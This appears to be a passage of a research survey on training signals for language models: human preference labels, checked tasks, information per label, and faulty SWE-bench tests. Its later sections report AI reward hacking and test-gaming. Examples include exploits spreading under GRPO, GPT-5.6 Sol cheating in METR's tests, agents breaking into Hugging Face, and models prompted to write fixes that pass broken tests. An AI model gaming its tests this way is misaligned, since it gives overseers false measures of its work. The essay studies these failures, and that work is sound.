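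The evidence suggests that short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend them. It is not known how far they can be extended, particularly in models much larger than those tested.

### Human knowledge as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI needs a different source of learning. David Silver was first author on the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They think high-quality human data will soon run out, and that imitating it cannot produce discoveries people have not made.

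Human raters usually judge an action before seeing its consequences. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and it is their main objection to human ratings. If the policy finds a better strategy that raters do not appreciate, the reward discourages it. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which depend on what happens in the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

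They give DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early example. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks each proof and could verify arguments no person had thought of. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Ratings from people can also be grounded. Silver and Sutton count a user's report on how a cake tasted as a grounded reward because the user has eaten the cake, but they consider an expert's opinion of the recipe prejudgement. The same difference mattered in an experiment by Liang and colleagues, where shopping assistants stopped exaggerating once raters saw how a purchase would turn out.

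The limit on performance from human feedback is probably higher than Silver and Sutton suggest, since some Atari policies trained on comparisons outplayed the expert whose demonstrations they started from. But Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted wrong arguments and faulty programs, which shows that a limit does exist.

People still supply the reference answers, although R1-Zero was free to find its own way of reaching them. If Yue and colleagues are right, the reasoning a language model uses to reach those answers still comes largely from human text. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with no human data.

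People also have to choose the grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit and likes, and OpenAI believes that a similar signal, users' thumbs-up ratings, contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Silver and Sutton propose letting users set the goal and report how satisfied they are, then adjusting the combination of signals accordingly. Human feedback would then guide a much larger amount of learning from the environment.

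### Dividing training between the two signals

For much everyday work, no program can check the result. Lambert gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where a good answer has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and many different answers would work. *SARL* (2026) calls reliance on checkable answers a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous. DeepSeek reached the same conclusion about R1. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used supervised training on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

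Developers have therefore kept preference training and added RLVR to it. Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, and that the main change is that they use far more RLVR and order the training stages differently. He lists Alibaba's Qwen 3 among the models with a recipe similar to R1's.

The order of preference training and RLVR varies between models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, explains that preference rewards became feasible in R1 only after earlier stages had made its reasoning robust. But in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues tested, preference training came first and RLVR last. Their preference training used fixed comparisons, which give the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than R1's final stage did.

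Some developers skip large-scale reinforcement learning and fine-tune their models on solutions from a model already trained with it. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 this way, using the same 800,000 examples. Other developers continue to expand their use of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's developers ended the training of one version with nearly four weeks of it on 220 GPUs. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and Lambert's summary of the model describes large-scale reinforcement learning for coding and for tasks in which the model takes actions.

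## How much a human label and a checked task each teach

The best way for a developer to divide spending between preference labels and checked tasks depends partly on how much a model learns from one more label or one more attempt at a task. Researchers have studied this by counting the labels a model needs to reach a given standard and by calculating how much information each signal can carry.

### Google DeepMind's experiment with fewer labels

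*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Earlier methods of choosing what to label had reportedly cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

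In the ordinary method, developers collect every label on the starting model's answers before they train the policy. DeepMind changed this in three ways.

The first change was continuous updating. After every 64 labels, DeepMind's system adjusts the reward model and then the policy, and the adjusted policy writes the next answers. This keeps the labels relevant to the policy's current answers, as Anthropic's weekly updates did, but DeepMind's system updates more than 300 times over 20,000 labels.

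Earlier attempts at continuous updating tended to improve for a while and then collapse. DeepMind prevented this with a second change, a small positive nudge. When the policy trains on a pair of answers, each answer gets the signal

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer it to the other answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the nudge. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, the signals without a nudge are +0.2 and −0.2, so training pushes one answer up exactly as hard as it pushes the other down. With a nudge of 0.01 (an invented value), they become +0.21 and −0.19, and the upward push is slightly stronger.

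The third change was to choose pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model contains 100 small extra networks that each predict which answer a rater would prefer, and the system requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

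Disagreement between the networks matters more than an uncertain outcome, as a calculation shows. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is what the result of a fair coin toss tells you. An event with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. The label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it teaches the reward model nothing, because every network expected an even split. Now suppose half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average is still 50%, but the label shows which half is more likely to be right, and this is worth $1 - H(0.9)$, or about 0.53 bits.

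### Simulated labels and the 1,000-fold projection

All the labels in the experiment came from a larger reward model rather than from people. Google had built this model from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human choices. The simulator scored both answers, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picked a winner at random according to that probability. It also compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts to measure the final results.

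The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn the preferences of one reward model from far fewer labels. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that the simulator's choices would be complex, as people's are. But the simulator has a single set of preferences that never changes, and its choices follow exactly the formula that the policy's reward model assumes. If the simulator has a bias, a policy that exploits it gets a better result. Real raters would also have to answer each batch of 64 before training could continue, which doesn't suit suppliers who deliver labels weekly.

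The tenfold saving is also relative to the simplest form of RLHF, which collects all the labels on the starting model's outputs. DeepMind tested a version closer to Anthropic's practice, retraining both models after every 25,600 labels, and it also did better than the simplest form. A developer who already refreshes labels would therefore save fewer of them.

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match ordinary RLHF on a billion labels with only a million, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted the following curve to each method's results, where $w$ is the win rate against the starting model, $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

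$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many labels as were tested. The projection is also sensitive to small errors in $b$. Moving from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies the new method's labels by 50, while the number ordinary RLHF needs to match it grows by a factor of 5,000. This requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method ($\log 5{,}000 / \log 50$). If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

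### More data without better results

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts while the reward model stayed the same. The reward rose steadily, but scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Asghari and colleagues contrast their own results with this paper, which they cite as finding that RLHF gains little from much more preference data. But the extra data were prompts for the policy, and a reward model that receives no new labels gains no information about what people want, however long the policy trains against it.

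Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions and tested how well the models picked the best of several solutions. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of questions, and adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to existing questions. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste. On a test of general chat, a policy trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than one trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data.

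Scaling up RLHF in other ways also brought diminishing returns. Going from one answer per prompt to four brought most of the benefit of generating more answers. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that increasing the newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made overall performance noticeably worse, and attributed this to a shortage of good prompts.

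The DeepMind results are compatible with these findings. DeepMind kept collecting labels for its reward model on the policy's latest answers and on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. How much a label teaches depends on when the developer collects it and which answers it compares, so the total number of labels is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

### Bits per token, episode and label

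In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from predicting text and from reinforcement learning. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so learning the actual next token provides at most about 16 bits. As the model improves, each token provides less information because the model can already guess more of the text. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

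In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit of information. R1's first version wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, so each token would yield less than 0.0001 bits. In a million-token software task, each token would yield at most 0.000001 bits. Ord concludes that a model has between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from for the same computing.

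The same calculation can include human labels. The agreement rates of OpenAI's labellers imply an accuracy of 84%. A rater with that accuracy provides at most $1 - H(0.84)$, or just under 0.37 bits, about which of two answers is better. The last column below assumes 12,000 tokens for an attempt at a task and 200 tokens for each of the two answers a rater compares.

| Signal | Most information it can give | Per token generated |
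|---|---|---|
| Next token of text, most of pre-training | About 3 bits | About 3 bits |
| Pass or fail, pass rate 50% | 1 bit | 0.00008 bits |
| Pass or fail, pass rate 3% | 0.19 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| One rater's choice between two answers | 0.37 bits | 0.0009 bits |

A human label carries about as much information as one attempt at a task with a 7% pass rate. Because chat answers are short, a label carries about 11 times as much information per token generated as even the most informative pass-or-fail attempt. Human labels therefore give more information for the same amount of computing, but they also take a rater's time.

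A reward model partly makes up for that cost by using what it learned from the labels to score new answers, but those scores add no new information about what people want. On these figures, 20,000 labels contain at most about 7,300 bits, however many answers the reward model scores.

By contrast, every verdict from a grader gives new information about the policy's latest attempt. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have supplied up to 5.3 million bits. That is far more than the labels in DeepMind's experiment could supply, but a model in pre-training would get as much from 1.8 million tokens, about 18 books of 100,000 tokens each. A grader can score any number of attempts, but at a pass rate of 99% each score yields only 0.08 bits. The developer then needs harder tasks, which may be expensive to write.

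Ord acknowledges that his figures are ceilings and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. He also grants that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, and that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does.

### Starting pass rates

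Ord's comparison mainly concerns the length of an attempt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a weak model would learn little from pass-or-fail rewards even if attempts were short. He imagines a question with a one-token answer. A model that gives the right answer with probability $p$ gains $-\log_2 p$ bits when shown the answer, but at most $H(p)$ bits when it learns only whether its guess was right.

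| Chance of a right answer | Shown the answer | Told only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The last row is misleading. Anyone who knows the answer can also mark the guess, so on average the answer is at least as informative as the mark. Patel's argument depends on the top rows. He reasons from the usual scaling trends that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 0.001% to 10% takes four such steps, and during nearly all of them a pass-or-fail reward provides almost no information. Training is also erratic at low pass rates, because each rare success causes a sudden large update.

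Pre-training therefore has to raise the pass rate to a useful level first, and a curriculum can then keep it there. Self-play does this automatically, because a program playing an equal opponent wins about half its games. Patel thinks this helps explain why self-play succeeded in AlphaGo. He also thinks low starting pass rates explain why RLVR seems mostly to bring out abilities a model already has, as Yue and colleagues found.

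### Fewer bits with a better aim

If checked tasks provide so little information, their success needs an explanation. Beren Millidge, who has worked on brain-inspired learning algorithms, offers one in a July 2026 blog post that he labels speculative. He at first agreed with Ord, but he points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains in a few hundred steps, and sometimes in as few as ten. Text prediction almost never improves a model that quickly.

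Millidge attributes the difference to what each method rewards. Text prediction trains a model to guess every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a solution works, so the useful information is mixed with much more irrelevant detail. A pass-or-fail reward contains very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task. As evidence, he says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

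Reinforcement learning is good at selecting among things a model can already do, but impractical for teaching it arbitrary facts. If a model can already approach a type of problem in 1,000 ways, picking out the best one takes about 10 bits, which a modest number of attempts could supply. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits. A model can get all of them from a single sentence that contains the number, but if it had to guess and was told only whether each guess was right, it would need about five billion guesses on average.

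Millidge accepts this limit, agreeing with Patel that the model first needs a reasonable pass rate. He says developers now raise that rate by adding a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks. He and Ord therefore disagree less about the amount of information than about how much it matters.

Two things weaken his case. Fast improvement does not prove that the reward taught the model anything, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved a lot with random rewards, which carry no information about the task. He also assumes, as he says in a footnote, that the reward is specified perfectly. If raters prefer flattery or a test accepts broken programs, the same precision will train the model efficiently towards the wrong goal.

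### Predictions that researchers have tested

If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, as the information argument implies, a model should be able to store what it learned in a very small change to its parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. One run on Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The smallest standard LoRA for that model has 3 million parameters and, as predicted, did as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small LoRAs fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. The lab also predicts that a small LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

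In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes). This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Much like Millidge, Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each method separates useful signal from irrelevant detail.

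The gain of 15 points probably overstates how much the model learned from training those 13 parameters. In another comparison in the same paper, with different settings, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version scored 91.8%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, that version's average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose earlier training may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer.

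Ord's more important guess is that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at the tasks it trains on but, unlike pre-training, improves it little on others. Millidge also expects the gains to be narrow, though he thinks pre-training only appears to generalise further because text covers so many subjects.

Researchers have tested part of this. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from an investment firm's AI laboratory, asks whether a model trained with RLVR has merely memorised its training problems. The reasoning again depends on size, because an update of a few kilobytes has no room to memorise half a million answers. In the simplest bound of this kind, if an update takes $C$ bits to describe and the model trains on $m$ random problems, its accuracy on new problems from the same source will, with probability $1-\delta$,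 fall short of its training accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 500,000 problems, the update can contain up to about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, if this gap is to stay within 10 percentage points. Bridgewater's full calculation includes more terms but also gives a limit of a few kilobytes. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with no limit on the size of the update, then trained a copy to imitate it using only a tiny update. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy they could guarantee on new problems was 9% to 51% above the original model's.

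That guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind, and Bridgewater leaves performance in other fields to future work. Morris and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning generalised better to unfamiliar tasks than supervised fine-tuning did, but Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. R1's training stages loosely fit his guess, since training on checked answers improved its mathematics far more than its chat answers. None of this directly tests whether models' abilities become narrower as developers replace pre-training with more reinforcement learning.

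Ord's estimates of how much computing reinforcement learning needs are also disputed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning brings the same gain as 100 times more computing when the model answers. In the web version of the essay, he guesses that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT models, up to GPT-4, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, and he links this to how little information each attempt provides. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his scaling estimate is based on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

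## Coding tasks whose tests are wrong or can be cheated

Millidge's case for checked tasks assumes that the reward is specified perfectly. In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from a test suite, and people who write test suites make mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that AI developers have used to compare their models' coding ability.

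### Faults in the SWE-bench tests

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix without seeing the tests. The model succeeds only if its code passes the tests that the programmer's fix passed and breaks nothing that the tests already covered.

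OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter unfair tasks out of SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One test suite imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix failed if it didn't include a function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

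The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in the second audit. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and impossible problems are bound to be common among those. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The tests for the other 362 probably reject few correct fixes, since o3 passed them reliably, but they could accept wrong ones.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training. Memorized details are especially useful when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter name from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description did not.

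OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The gap between the two reviews shows that deciding whether a test is fair is a human judgement. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

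The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

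### The same faults in training data

A faulty benchmark misleads people who read the scores, but it does not change the model. Many training tasks, however, are built in the same way, with a change from a project's history as the task and the accompanying tests as the grader. According to OpenAI, these tests are poorly suited to grading because programmers write them to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to judge every possible solution.

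Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong fixes in data already used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts at repairing bugs planted in real projects, each kept because its code passed the tests. Rajan had a language model write more inputs for each task, then ran the accepted code and the reference fix on them. Of 873 attempts whose code was not identical to the reference, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference in a case that the task description covered.

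More than half of those differences were harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. A second model also reviewed them. Both models judged 6.4% of the attempts wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. No person checked these verdicts.

Rajan found lower rates in two public datasets whose tasks come from real project histories, 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces. For two of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same change, so code that ignored the reported problem could pass.

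### False rejections and false acceptances

A grader can fail correct work (a false rejection) or pass wrong work (a false acceptance). Programs that check mathematics answers are prone to false rejections, because a correct answer may come in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers such a program marked wrong were right. Language models that act as graders are more prone to false acceptances. In other work the paper cites, such models accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about careful reasoning.

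False rejections mostly waste training. Suppose the tests require a function name that the description does not give. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group use other names, they all fail, and the group provides no training signal. If one attempt guesses the right name, it gets an advantage of about +2.65. Training then pushes the policy towards that guess and away from seven fixes that may have worked as well.

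Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a grader's errors do lasting damage. If $a$ is the chance that the grader accepts a wrong attempt and $b$ is the chance that it rejects a correct one, the important quantity is

$$J = (1-b) - a$$

Rad and colleagues model GRPO training with an unreliable grader, using $J$ for the pass rate of correct attempts minus the pass rate of wrong ones. In their model, correct answers become more common whenever $J$ is positive, and grading errors only slow the improvement. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A grader that rejects 30% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work has a $J$ of 0.5, so it would still train the policy toward correct answers. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks. Accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero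 and fell when it was below.

A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace the reward $R$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat R = \frac{R - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. A correct attempt then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as with a perfect grader. GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues put the corrected values into the update directly. Their second method needs only $b$, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

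These calculations assume that every wrong attempt has the same chance of passing, but a test suite either always accepts a particular wrong program or always rejects it. A suite might accept only 1% of wrong attempts, which gives a $J$ close to 1, and still always accept one particular kind. *Checking the Checkers* reviews experiments and concludes that the damage depends on whether the policy can trigger the error. False acceptances that the policy could exploit made training level off early or collapse. Systematic errors that it could not trigger did gradual or limited harm. Random errors mostly delayed learning, though they also lowered the final result when the training budget was fixed and the policy had a drift penalty.

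### How an exploit spreads

A simplified model shows why one reliable exploit matters so much. Suppose the exploit always passes and honest attempts at the same task pass 5% of the time. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, in which ways of answering that earn more than the average become more common. In the simplest version of this process, each training step multiplies the odds of trying the exploit by

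$$e^{\eta\,(r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}})} = e^{0.5 \times (1 - 0.05)} = e^{0.475} \approx 1.61$$

Here each $r$ is an average reward, and $\eta$ is the training step size, set to 0.5 for illustration. If the policy initially tries the exploit in 1% of attempts, the odds of an exploit attempt are 1 to 99. Ten steps multiply those odds by $e^{4.75}$, or about 116, raising them to 1.17 to 1.

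| Training steps | Attempts that use the exploit | Measured pass rate | Attempts that really solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 56% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 93% | 93% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% | 0.04% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think that training had gone extremely well.

The exploit spreads quickly because honest attempts earn so little reward. If honest attempts passed 60% of the time, the exploit would need 23 steps to reach half of all attempts, and by then honest work would probably have improved too. Cheating therefore has the largest advantage on hard tasks, and developers need harder tasks as their models improve. An exploit that the policy never tries cannot spread, but a long training run gives the policy many opportunities to find one by accident.

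*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with graders that had a faulty rule built in. When one rule accepted every wrong answer that contained a certain word, training collapsed. When the rule accepted these answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the rule, and training was almost normal. In the paper's simplified model, an exploit loses its advantage once honest work passes more often than it does, which may explain these results.

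### False acceptances without cheating

Many false acceptances are genuine attempts with bugs that the tests miss, rather than attempts to cheat. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these affect training. Two sets of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems for 400 steps. One set based the reward on the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other on a separate suite of about 105 per problem.

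The original tests overstated the success of the model trained on them by 8.4 percentage points. Yet when Zhang used the larger suite to score both models on new problems, the model trained on the larger suite was only 0.2 points ahead, a difference chance could easily explain. Before training, the model already produced wrong programs that passed the original tests, and these did not become more common during training. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found little difference on new problems.

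Zhang found that nearly half of the false acceptances were of programs with real bugs, so quirks of the larger test suite don't explain all the errors. The effect was probably small because a bug that happens to pass on one problem doesn't help on the next, while a trick that works on many graders becomes more useful the more often the policy tries it. The result may not hold for larger models and longer tasks, where a policy has more chances to find such tricks.

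Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Verified suggest that stronger models find more ways to pass tests without solving the problem. When Rajan asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to do this, it produced passing code that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Rajan gave both models the tests and part of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without the excerpt from the fix, the newer model's rate was 32.0%. Some of this code may have been a valid alternative solution, but the comparison shows that how easily a test suite can be cheated depends partly on the model it is used to grade.

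### Reward hacking in practice

Models also hack rewards without being told to. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, reports that an agent learned during reinforcement learning to fill its output with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model grading the output, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped this.

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also misbehave on other tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025, using coding environments from the company's real training. Rajan summarises the finding as reward hacking that generalises to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions outside the original task. A cheatable test could therefore do more harm than teaching the model one skill badly. Zhang points out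 that the effect depends on the model's actions having the meaning of cheating, which an ordinary bug that slips past the tests does not have.

Cheating can also make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

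METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

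| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Other evidence, including scores OpenAI supplied, led METR to think the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

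METR observed this cheating in tests, so its result does not show which part of training caused it. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

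### Errors that repeat exactly

Unlike a rater, a test suite normally gives the same verdict on the same program every time, so its errors are easier to find and fix. Anyone can rerun a wrong program that passed, work out which case the tests leave out, add a test for it and confirm that the program now fails. Rajan compared hundreds of accepted fixes with their references and paid \$45.88 in fees for the language model that wrote the extra inputs. Zhang found the weak tests before training by having the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.80.

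Bias among raters is harder to remove than an error in a test. A developer can rewrite the instructions for raters who favour confident answers, but cannot rerun their judgement, the way a test can be rerun, to confirm that the bias has gone.

Because a test suite repeats its errors exactly, a policy can exploit an error every time. A trick that deceives half of all raters earns an average reward of one half, while a trick that a test suite misses earns full reward at every attempt. Raters' inconsistency gives only weak protection. In the simplified model, where honest work passes 5% of the time, an exploit that works half the time still comes to make up over half of all attempts, after about 20 steps instead of the ten needed by one that always works. Most policies trained on human feedback also train against a reward model rather than directly against raters, and a reward model repeats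 its errors exactly and is open to over-optimisation.

### Hardening the graders

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a benchmark. Its developers reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. AI agents flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which were real, an average of 33 minutes per task in the original set. To check a repair, someone had to solve the task again without seeing the reference. The developers also locked down the grading process, because grading inside the model's working environment had allowed further exploits.

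Even so, Rajan found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task twice, once with only the information a policy would have and once with the tests visible. Typical exploits handled only the tested inputs correctly. Rajan did not run the same attacks on the original version, so the result does not show how much the repair reduced the problem.

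Repeated rounds of attack and repair can make graders harder to cheat. Rajan cites a project on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for models, in which one AI system looked for ways to cheat the graders and another patched them. Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. A general trick that works on 12% of tasks earns less reward than honest work that passes half the time. But a policy that could recognise the remaining weak tasks would still gain by cheating on those.

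Stricter tests can reject correct code. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those that ran properly also rejected the correct fix. A second model judged whether each test blocked its exploit, but about half of the positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong. The reliable method is to run every new test on both the correct fix and the exploit, and keep it only if the fix passes and the exploit fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data.

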